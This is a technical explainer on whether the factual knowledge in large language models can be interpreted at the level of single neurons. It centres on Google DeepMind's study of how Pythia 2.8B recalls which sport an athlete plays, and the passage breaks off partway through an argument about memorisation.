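# Is Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models Uninterpretable at the Neuron Level?

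## What it would mean to understand a stored fact neuron by neuron

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, and they learn many facts in the process. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", even a fairly small model continues with "basketball". The prompt does not contain that answer, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer how weights produce behaviour, and one of its open questions is whether anyone can explain how a model recalls a fact at the level of single neurons. The question took its present form in December 2023, when a team at Google DeepMind reported that it had mostly failed to work out how one model looks up which sport an athlete plays. The team wrote that the mechanism "may be fundamentally uninterpretable",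 but added that it was nowhere near ruling out an explanation.

### The parts of a model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Michael Jordan" makes two. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer overwrites a vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result, so the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ does this:

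$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is what the layer's attention part adds and $m$ is what its MLP part adds (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron).

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads, each of which copies information to a position from earlier ones. The vector at "Jordan" can therefore receive information from "Michael", but not from "plays the sport of", which comes later. So whatever the model looks up at "Jordan" cannot depend on which fact about him is needed.

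The MLP part, usually just "MLP layer", works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple function to every number that comes out, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, give the sizes for GPT-3: vectors of 12,288 numbers, just under 50,000 neurons in each MLP layer, and 96 such layers, which together hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion weights. Written as a sum over neurons, an MLP layer computes

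$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i + c$$

Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which determine when it fires, and output weights $v_i$, which determine what it then adds to the residual stream. The constant $c$ is another bias. The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, or GELU, a smoother version.

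### One neuron, one fact

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of these vectors. If there is a direction for "first name Michael", then the dot product of that direction with the vector at "Jordan" measures how strongly the vector carries the property. Sanderson and Sun use this idea to build an imaginary neuron that stores one fact. Let is_michael and is_jordan each be 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is not. Give the neuron input weights equal to the sum of the two directions, and a bias of −1. It then computes `ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan - 1)`, which is an AND gate:

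| Name | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 0 |

If the neuron's output weights point along a "basketball" direction, the layer adds "basketball" to the residual stream for Michael Jordan but not for the other names. The same output weights could also encode "Chicago Bulls" and the number 23.

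Looking up people by name needs a non-linear step, which the ReLU provides here. Suppose the model instead scored names for basketball by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. The scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan (another basketball player) would then have the same total as the scores of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players passed the threshold for basketball, at least one of the mixed-up names would pass it too. Within an MLP layer, the non-linear step happens in the neurons.

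If real models worked like this, explaining a stored fact would mean finding its neuron and reading the weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave some reason to hope for this. It proposed treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. The input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output weights are a value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. Geva, Schuster and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled ten neurons from every layer, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a neuron's passages, and found at least one for every neuron in the sample. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer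 responded to text about television shows.

The same experiments also count against the simple picture. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, and the 25 strongest examples reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. So even where the keys are readable, the output combines hundreds of values. The key-value reading is still used to describe the formula, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it. But the formula fits any MLP layer, including one whose entries make no sense to a human.

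### Superposition

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah explained why neurons seemed so important to understanding a network. The note compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its neurons to the program's variables. A weight connecting two neurons means little without knowing what the neurons stand for, just as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for. Neurons are also a natural place to look because the activation function acts on each of them separately, which Olah argued often aligns features with single neurons. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things.

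Superposition is the leading explanation. A network with a separate neuron for every person, place and phrase would quickly run out of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. One of these networks, built to compute absolute values, showed that a network can also do calculations on overlapping features.

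High-dimensional geometry leaves room for superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Sanderson and Sun report a reader's estimate that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions could hold well over 40 billion directions if angles of 85 degrees are acceptable. The effect needs many dimensions, and Sanderson found a coding mistake in an earlier demonstration that used only 100. Superposition also causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates its neighbours. Models can tolerate this because any one text involves only a few of the features they represent, and the activation function filters out much of the weak noise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) still treats superposition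 as a working hypothesis that later work could overturn.

Evidence from real language models fits this account, especially in the early layers, which matter for names. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models for small sets of neurons that signal particular features. In the early layers, models represented compound terms such as "social security" through combinations of neurons, each of which also fired for many unrelated phrases. Neurons that appeared to be dedicated to one feature, such as Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. Recognising "Michael Jordan" from its two tokens is similar to recognising "social security", so the neurons involved probably also fire for many unrelated phrases.

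### The broad path of recall

Researchers made faster progress on the coarser question of which layers and positions do what than on understanding individual neurons. They used two tools, linear probes and ablation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as an athlete's sport, from the model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on athletes it has not seen before, the information is present in an accessible form, but this does not prove that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers ablate a part of the model, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. Ablation can miss a part's role because another part may take over its work.

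In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used such interventions on GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 factual prompts for each model, and described recall as a three-step process.

The vector at the last token of the subject's name first accumulates facts about the subject. To measure this, the researchers decoded the vector as if it were the model's output, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". When the researchers cancelled the early MLP layers' additions at this position in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention. Later work calls this step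 fact lookup, or enrichment.

Information from the words that express the relation, such as "plays the sport of", then moves to the final token of the prompt. Next, attention heads in later layers attend from the final token to the name and extract the attribute the prompt asks for. Blocking attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer wrote the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP layers. Some of the knowledge seems to be stored in the attention heads themselves, since in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights paired the subject with the attribute. Decoding intermediate vectors through the output vocabulary is only approximate, especially in early layers, so the exact percentages are less reliable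 than the overall pattern.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied the extraction step in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They tested whether one fixed linear map per relation, $Ws + b$, could produce the model's answer from a name's enriched vector $s$. They estimated each map from the model's derivatives on eight examples. For 48% of the 47 relations they tried, the map reproduced the model's own answers for most subjects, but it failed to do so for other relations, such as the CEO of a company. The method did far worse on the name's initial vector, before the early layers had processed it, which again suggests that the lookup happens in those layers.

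Recent work explains part of that unevenness. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that such maps agreed with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. The researchers could predict much of the variation across 28 relations (rank correlation 0.74) from what the model tended to produce after "is known for", without using the relation. Linear readout seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the enriched vector. Having few possible answers also helps, as with the gender of a name.

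Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that extraction is only partly selective. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads extract facts about the subject whichever fact the prompt calls for, so they promote "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads promote countries in general, almost regardless of the name. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers boost the whole class of plausible answers. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one that all these components promote.

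Most researchers still start from this outline, which is several years old. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "a canonical picture", and *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the name and later layers at the final token, in every language model it tested. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations in attention more than in MLP layers.

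Recalling a fact also seems to involve several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. On its measure of causal effect, restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 0.24, restoring the next eight MLP layers alone recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94. No single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. The set usually contained several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts a different set also worked. If a fact has no single layer, it seems unlikely to have a single neuron.

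### Three things one might want explained

"Understanding how the model knows that Michael Jordan plays basketball" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often little help in understanding the others.

One kind of understanding is knowing, for each neuron that matters to the fact, what makes it fire and what it writes. The AND gate would be a perfect explanation of this kind. The students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues in 2020 were working toward such explanations.

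Understanding a stored fact can also mean understanding the lookup mechanism, by which the weights turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into "basketball". An explanation of this mechanism can use any basis, meaning any choice of directions as its variables, so it does not need individually meaningful neurons. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that superposition is not a problem here, because a weight matrix still maps a direction spread over many neurons to a definite output, and the stored association then holds between directions. This is true of the matrices, but the activation function computes the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan", and it acts on each neuron separately. Most of the difficulty is therefore in explaining how thousands of separate ReLUs or GELUs transform the chosen directions.

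The remaining target is the content of the representation, meaning what the enriched vector at "Jordan" holds and in what form later layers can read it. Beckmann's distinction between two kinds of belief helps separate this content from the mechanism. The association between Jordan and basketball is in the weights even while the model is processing a recipe, but it becomes active in a vector only when the name appears. Probes and the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues examine the active vector, so they can succeed completely without explaining how the model looks up the association.

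### Three senses of "uninterpretable"

In its strongest sense, "uninterpretable" means that no explanation is shorter than a list of the facts themselves. If nothing about an athlete's name indicates the sport, a complete account may need an entry for every athlete. This is a claim about the model and the task, and one good short explanation would refute it.

A weaker claim is that an explanation exists but finding it would take an infeasible amount of work. Olah compared polysemantic networks to programs with strange memory layouts, which are much harder, but not impossible, to reverse-engineer. Failed attempts support this claim, but a better tool could overturn it.

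Finding an explanation may also be possible but not worth the effort, depending on what researchers want it for. They may only need to know what the enriched vector contains to check whether a model has recognised a person, but they have more reason to care how the lookup works if they want to delete a fact from the weights.

People who disagree about whether factual knowledge is interpretable are sometimes answering different questions. Someone can consistently hold that the neurons will never make sense one at a time, that the lookup mechanism can be recovered with enough work, and that the content of the representation is already fairly legible. The word "fundamentally" in the Google DeepMind team's conclusion suggests that no short explanation exists, but a failed search alone is mainly evidence that one is hard to find.

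## Reverse-engineering one task: which sport an athlete plays

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain one narrow case of factual recall down to the level of neurons. They gave the language model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and studied how its weights turn the name into "basketball". Most earlier successes in mechanistic interpretability concerned behaviours that depend on a few parts of a model. The team expected this behaviour to involve many neurons in superposition, and hoped that understanding one example thoroughly would show how models compute in superposition.

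### Why athletes

Facts are a natural place to look for superposition. A model can always benefit from learning more of them, so training should push it to pack them tightly. They also seldom interfere with each other, because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's on the same token. The model must also combine the tokens in a name. Many people are called "Adam" and many are called "Smith", so it cannot store facts about Adam Smith in the vector of either token alone. Neither part of an athlete's name usually reveals the sport, so the team expected the model to have memorised most of the answers.

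The team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept about 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. This 32-layer model was the smallest that could do so for many athletes. Each prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which indicated that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three. Without the example, the model gave a lot of probability to "his" or "her" as the next word.

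The model is right about every athlete who passed the filter, because the filter removed those it got wrong. Some of the right answers may be lucky guesses, in which case there is no stored fact to find. If the model guessed at random among three sports for a thousand athletes, it would get about 333 right, and a filter that kept every correct answer would keep them all. The Google DeepMind team set the 50% threshold to reduce this problem but thought that some bias probably remained.

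### Cutting the model down

The team worked backwards from the answer. For a prompt about Tim Duncan, it replaced one component's direct contribution to the output with that component's contribution from a prompt about, say, a baseball player, and measured how much the lead of "basketball" over "baseball" shrank. Only a few components had much effect. The important attention heads mostly attended from the final token of the prompt to the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, or L16H20 (layers and heads are numbered from zero). The next five heads got much of their information from L16H20's output at the name.

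For a given attention pattern, an attention head applies a fixed linear map to the activations at the positions it attends to. The team multiplied L16H20's map by the output weights for the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football", which gave a linear probe made entirely from the model's own weights. Accuracy was still 98% when this probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards. The probe needs no training data, so it is harder to overfit than an ordinary one. It uses only the last token of a name, so some of the 2% error probably comes from long names that the model recognises before that token.

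The same probe identified the sport with about 90% accuracy at layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. Later MLP layers still affected the answer, and the team guessed that they amplify information about the sport that is already present. Geva and colleagues saw a similar build-up in GPT-2 for the ice hockey player Mark Messier. When they decoded his vector through the model's vocabulary, the top tokens at layer 25 still included "Jr", "Sr" and "era", and at layer 35 they included "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". The sport appeared much later than it did with the probe, perhaps because decoding shows a property only once it dominates the vector, while a probe is designed to detect that specific property.

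Next the team simplified the input by giving the model only a name, preceded by a start-of-text marker. Accuracy fell slightly, so the model mostly looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Removing all attention from layer 2 onwards also did little damage, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 reduced accuracy drastically. Attention in those two layers brings the first name to the surname's position, and after that the MLP layers alone can look up the sport.

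For athletes with a two-token name, one token for each part, the team could go further. It removed MLP layer 1 and fixed the attention patterns so that they no longer varied with the name. What reached layer 2 was then literally a sum of one vector for the first name, one for the surname and a constant:

$$h_1 = e_{\text{first}} + e_{\text{last}} + c, \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) \quad \text{for } \ell = 2,\dots,6$$

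The vectors $e_{\text{first}}$ and $e_{\text{last}}$ come from two separate tables, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname. The probe reads the sport from $h_6$. Google DeepMind calls this pipeline the effective model, and the team then tried to explain how it works. Its five MLP layers contain about 50,000 neurons.

| What is left of the model | Athletes | Accuracy |
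|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | 100% |
| Linear probe replaces layer 16 onwards | All | 98% |
| Also no context and no attention from layer 2; probe applied after layer 15 | All | 94% |
| The same, with the probe applied after layer 6 | All | 85% |
| Also no MLP layer 1 | All | 81% |
| Effective model: sum of two name vectors, then MLP layers 2 to 6 | Two-token names | 86% |

The last row covers fewer athletes, so it does not show that accuracy went up again. The team stopped at layer 6 partly for convenience. Accuracy rose fairly continuously as they included more layers, with smaller gains after about layer 5. Almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15 would have been defensible.

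An experiment in *Relation Before Entity* (2026) supports the split between a lookup at the name and a later extraction. It copied vectors between prompts that asked the same question about different entities. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the name made the model answer about the other entity in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the vector at the final token did so in only about 2.4%. In late layers, copying at the name had this effect in 2% to 4% of cases, and copying at the final token in 88% to 97%.

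So the team had good reason to think it had found the right part of the model. It had also reduced the problem to the unusually clean one of explaining how five MLP layers map the sum of two vectors to a sport.

### What a sum of names hides

The sum brings back the problem of swapped names described earlier. A neuron in layer 2 takes the dot product of its input weights with $h_1$, which comes to a score $p$ for the first name plus a score $q$ for the surname, apart from a constant. The real names and the swapped ones therefore have the same total:

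$$\big[p(\text{Michael}) + q(\text{Jordan})\big] + \big[p(\text{Tim}) + q(\text{Duncan})\big] = \big[p(\text{Michael}) + q(\text{Duncan})\big] + \big[p(\text{Tim}) + q(\text{Jordan})\big]$$

So no choice of weights lets the neuron fire for both real players without also firing for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

The problem does not shrink as the neuron covers more players. Suppose a group of players all have different first names and different surnames, and we form every mixed-up name by pairing one player's first name with another's surname. The average score of the mixed-up names exactly equals that of the real ones, because each first name and each surname has the same weight in both averages. False alarms are harmless for names that nobody has, but common first names and surnames also recombine into the names of other real people, some of whom play baseball.

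The model must therefore do something non-linear before it can sort athletes by sport, and the team had two ideas about what that might be.

### Two hypotheses

The simpler hypothesis is single-step detokenisation. The researchers use "detokenisation" to mean turning the tokens of a name or phrase into a representation of what they stand for together. The hypothesis starts from the AND gate described earlier. Using one neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so under this hypothesis each neuron helps represent many athletes, and many neurons together represent each athlete.

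A neuron that serves both Jordan and Duncan computes roughly "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)". As argued above, it also fires for mixed-up names such as "Tim Jordan", and it must promote facts about both men whenever it fires. Under the hypothesis, the model can tolerate these errors because another of Jordan's neurons would pair him with a different set of athletes and so make different errors. When the layers add up the neurons' outputs, the correct facts about Jordan would reinforce one another and the errors would mostly cancel.

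The other hypothesis is hash and lookup. In computing, a hash function scrambles its input into a random-looking output, so that even similar inputs end up far apart. The first few MLP layers would do something similar to names, turning the sum for each name into a new vector nearly at right angles to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later layers would then map these vectors to facts.

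Hashing would solve the problem of swapped names. Suppose a neuron's input weights are the sum of the hashed vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Michael Duncan's hashed vector is nearly perpendicular to both, so the neuron barely responds to it. One "basketball" neuron could then serve every basketball player the model knows. All the knowledge would be in the lookup layers, since even an untrained MLP layer with random weights should scramble its input fairly well.

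If single-step detokenisation is right, neurons read the name and write facts directly, so one layer could in principle replace the five, and the same neurons matter for every fact the model stores about Jordan. If hash and lookup is right, the layers depend on one another, different facts about Jordan can use different neurons, and the early layers process famous and unknown names in the same way. The Google DeepMind team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form so that experiments could refute them, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

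### Testing the single step

If every neuron reads the name directly, no MLP layer depends on the output of another. The team tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of MLP layers in turn, replacing what one layer passed to the other with an average value. They did not change what each layer sent to the attention heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the cut connections started at layer 2.

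The team took this result as evidence against only the simplest form of the hypothesis, because layer 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have learned to depend on it. Cutting the connection would then hurt performance even though layer 2 had computed nothing of interest.

The next experiment concerned whether the same neurons serve every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete:

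- he plays basketball
- he went to college in North Carolina
- the NBA drafted him in 1984
- he plays for the Chicago Bulls
- he is the majority owner of the Charlotte Hornets
- he starred in *Space Jam*
- he plays in the NBA
- he represented the US at the 1992 Olympics
- he wore the number 23

For each neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6, the Google DeepMind team replaced its activity at "Jordan" with its average over all 1,500 athletes and recorded how the probability of each correct answer changed. If the same neurons supply every fact, a neuron that affects the answer "Bulls" should also affect the answer "23". The team reported very low correlations between the effects on different facts, except for a moderate correlation between the draft year and the Olympic year, perhaps because both answers are years.

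This result conflicts with the hypothetical neuron in the previous section, whose output weights encode "basketball", "Chicago Bulls" and 23 together. If Pythia has neurons that detect Michael Jordan, each seems to supply only some of the facts about him. But the experiment covers only one athlete, and removing neurons one at a time can give misleading results when other parts of the model compensate.

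The most elaborate test asked whether the neurons that pass the sport to L16H20 do the combining themselves. For this the team used a measure called non-linear excess. Let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and let $E$ be a neuron's average activity over the names that fit a description. The measure is

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

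It is positive for a neuron that computes AND, negative for one that computes OR, and zero for one that just adds up its evidence:

| Neuron computes | Michael Jordan | Other Jordans | Other Michaels | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The team took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from its two-token athletes and ran every combination through the model. It then compared each neuron's excess just before and after the GELU. Any excess before the GELU must come from an earlier layer, and the neuron only passes it on. An increase across the GELU means the neuron has computed some of the AND itself. The team weighted these increases by how strongly each neuron feeds L16H20, added them up, and divided by the total excess that reaches the sport probe through L16H20.

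If single-step detokenisation were true, the ratio should be close to 1, but the median was about 0.23. Most of the combining had evidently happened in earlier neurons, whose output other neurons then used. The Google DeepMind team called this strong evidence against the hypothesis but warned against relying on it too heavily, since the measure is a difference of differences and involved many subjective choices. One such choice was to ignore any negative excess before the GELU, though attempts to correct for this still left the ratio far from 1.

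None of the three experiments is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses and all count against a one-step lookup. The 23% is also consistent with a minority of neurons working roughly as the hypothesis describes.

### The baseball neuron

Although this computation is diffuse, the team found one neuron that was easy to describe. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. When a random baseball player is compared with a random athlete from another sport, the neuron is more active for the baseball player 89.3% of the time.

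The model also uses the neuron's output, which passes through L16H20 and makes "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely. Fixing the neuron at its average value raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to about 75%. Since it stayed that high, the model must have other ways of getting to "baseball".

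It is less clear what the neuron responds to. Its input weights partly align with its output weights (cosine similarity 0.456), so it partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already written. When the team removed the part of the input weights that aligns with the baseball directions, the neuron still ranked baseball players higher 83% of the time. So it also uses other information about these names, which the team could not identify.

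The label "baseball neuron" fits less well outside the athlete prompts. On news articles, the neuron fired in baseball contexts and to some extent for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that it fires on "goal" because it partly signals "this is not American football", which would fit its effect on the output. Nobody appears to have tested this. So even for the most readable neuron in the circuit, the effect on the output is clear but the inputs that activate it are only partly understood, and understanding this neuron does little to explain the other 50,000 or so.

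### Testing hash and lookup

The failure of the single-step hypothesis and a neuron that seems to look something up made the hash-and-lookup hypothesis more plausible. In a pure version of this hypothesis, the scrambled vectors for athletes in the same sport share no pattern, so a linear probe trained on some athletes should do no better than chance on new ones until the lookup begins, and should then improve suddenly.

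The team trained probes after each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this with ten random splits because the data were noisy. Probes on the plain sum of name vectors were already about 50% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing, because some names contain a distinctive token. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5 that the baseball neuron in layer 5 partly explains. So information about the sport is present in the layers that should only be scrambling.

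Hashing should also work equally well on any pair of tokens, known or not. The team paired every first name in its data with every surname and compared the names of known athletes with the rest. MLP layers produced longer vectors for the known names, even in layer 1, which plays no role in the effective model. That layer seems to help determine whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether later heads extract a sport.

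A third consequence did hold up. Hashing has to destroy the additive structure that causes the trouble with swapped names. If an MLP layer $M$ were linear, its outputs would satisfy $M(\text{Michael Jordan}) + M(\text{Tim Duncan}) = M(\text{Michael Duncan}) + M(\text{Tim Jordan})$. The team measured how far the layers depart from this with the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lVert M(A) + M(B) - M(C) - M(D) \rVert}{\lVert M(A) + M(B) - M(C') - M(D') \rVert}$$

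where $A$ and $B$ are two known athletes, $C$ and $D$ are the same names with the surnames swapped, and $C'$ and $D'$ are unrelated unknown names. A linear layer gives 0. A layer for which Michael Duncan has no more to do with Michael Jordan than any stranger does gives 1.

Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream, which also carries the original sum, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to about 0.5 after layer 6. Any non-linear layer breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the test after randomly shuffling the layers' weights, and the scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Training has evidently made these layers better at separating names that share a token. They separate unknown names about equally well, as hashing would require.

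This supports the claim that hashing is one thing the early layers do, but it supports hash and lookup as a whole much more weakly. Any mechanism that can tell Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan must break the additive structure somewhere, and the AND gates of the rival hypothesis would also break it.

The team ran one more test for lookup. If the baseball neuron looks up individuals, it should respond to something unique to each player. So the team took each athlete's vector, removed every component that the vectors of the roughly 1,500 other athletes could reproduce, and measured the neuron's response to what remained. The response still ranked baseball players higher about 60% of the time, against 50% for chance. One of the researchers was excited by this at first, but the Google DeepMind team later decided that it proves little. Each athlete's vector contains a lot of individual variation,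 so 1,500 of them may not capture a shared "plays baseball" direction exactly. Some of that direction could therefore remain after the subtraction and produce the 60%.

Hash and lookup is thus false in its pure form. A partial version remains possible, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also produce some evidence about the sport, which the later layers strengthen. The Google DeepMind team thought its evidence broadly supported this version but admitted that it is extremely hard to falsify. It is consistent with both a smooth and a sudden rise in probe accuracy. Any other proposal could have the same problem, since a refuted hypothesis usually has similar versions that the data do not exclude. The team wrote that it was "unclear how to avoid an endless sequence of ad hoc hypotheses".

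### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues were more confident about what the early layers produce than about how they produce it. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table of vectors called embeddings. The researchers proposed that the early layers do something similar for names and phrases, identifying a unit such as "Michael Jordan" or "Queen Elizabeth II" from the most recent tokens and writing a vector for it at its last token. They call this vector a multi-token embedding, and linear projections of it give the sport, the team and other attributes.

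The last token is the natural place for such a vector. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) explains this with the Space Needle in Seattle. A model that processes text from left to right cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it reaches "Needle", because "Space" could also be the start of *Space Jam* or "space station".

However, the vector does not always hold the full name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Phi-2 could regenerate an entity's full name from the vector at its last token 64% of the time without context and 93% of the time with it, and concludes that models do not generally store the whole name there. Success depended more on how often the entity occurs in text than on the number of tokens in its name. This matters little for the sport task, because a model can recognise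 someone and recall their sport without being able to regenerate their name from the same vector.

Google DeepMind also tested the broader idea that early layers only process nearby tokens. The team ran ordinary text through Pythia and compared the vector at each token with the vector the model produced when it saw only that token and up to nine before it. The two were similar in the early layers, and the similarity fell gradually up to about layer 10. But even at layer 0 the cosine similarity was often below 0.95, so early layers specialise in local processing but also use some distant text. Punctuation and words such as "and" or "of" depended most on the wider context, which makes sense because the tokens just before a comma often add little to its meaning.

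### Limits and verdict

The study tried to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each using only 1,500 athletes and three possible answers. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that very different accounts of what the neurons do could fit so little data. They also expect Pythia 2.8B to store more than 50,000 facts, so most of what these neurons do in ordinary text is unrelated to athletes.

It also covers only one relation in one model. The location of the lookup seems to generalise. *Too Late to Recall* reports that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accept images as well as text, use the same two sites whether the prompt names an entity or shows a picture of it. But this result is about which layers matter, and the neurons inside those layers could still be arranged differently in different models. For instance, later researchers have reported single neurons tied to individual entities,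 most clearly in a model other than Pythia.

The team did most of this work before sparse autoencoders became popular, and did not try them. These are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The team said it would probably use them if it started again, but doubted that they would solve the problem. A sparse autoencoder might well find features such as "first name is Michael", "plays basketball" or even "is Michael Jordan", but these would describe an MLP layer's input and output vectors. Explaining the layer itself would still require following each feature through the GELUs of all the neurons it is spread across.

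After six to seven months of full-time work, the Google DeepMind team essentially gave up, concluding that it had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". Its best guess was that the early layers have little further internal structure to interpret, partly because memorised facts follow no general rule that a network could learn. It recommended treating these layers as a lookup table with unexplained contents, and studying what the resulting vectors represent and how later layers use them. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and favoured other approaches, but he still counted the project among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

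The team qualified this verdict. It had tested only a few specific hypotheses that reflected its lead researcher's intuitions, out of very many possible ones, and it expected that it had missed useful techniques. It extrapolated from athletes to other facts about named things, and thought that recall with several steps or a richer structure might work differently. It saw the failure as evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model, but not against the usefulness of interpretability, because it expected most safety-relevant computation to happen in later layers. The team said it would still be excited to see someone succeed, partly because it found its own explanation unsatisfying without an account of the weights.

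## The argument that memorised facts leave nothing to interpret

The Google DeepMind team thought the task itself, and not only a lack of better tools, might explain its failure. In the fourth of its five posts on the project, it argued that a task like recalling athletes' sports may have no meaningful steps between the name and the answer. The argument concerns memorisation in general, so it would apply well beyond Pythia and athletes.

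### The argument step by step

In a pure memorisation task, the examples seen in training give no help with new ones beyond base rates. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. The team distinguished two kinds of feature that a network might use. A microfeature describes a single example or a tiny group of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes many examples, such as "first name is George". The argument then runs as follows:

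1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps to determine the answer. If one did, it would also help with new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
2. Every value inside the network therefore represents either a macrofeature that is irrelevant to the answer or some combination of microfeatures, such as a weighted sum.
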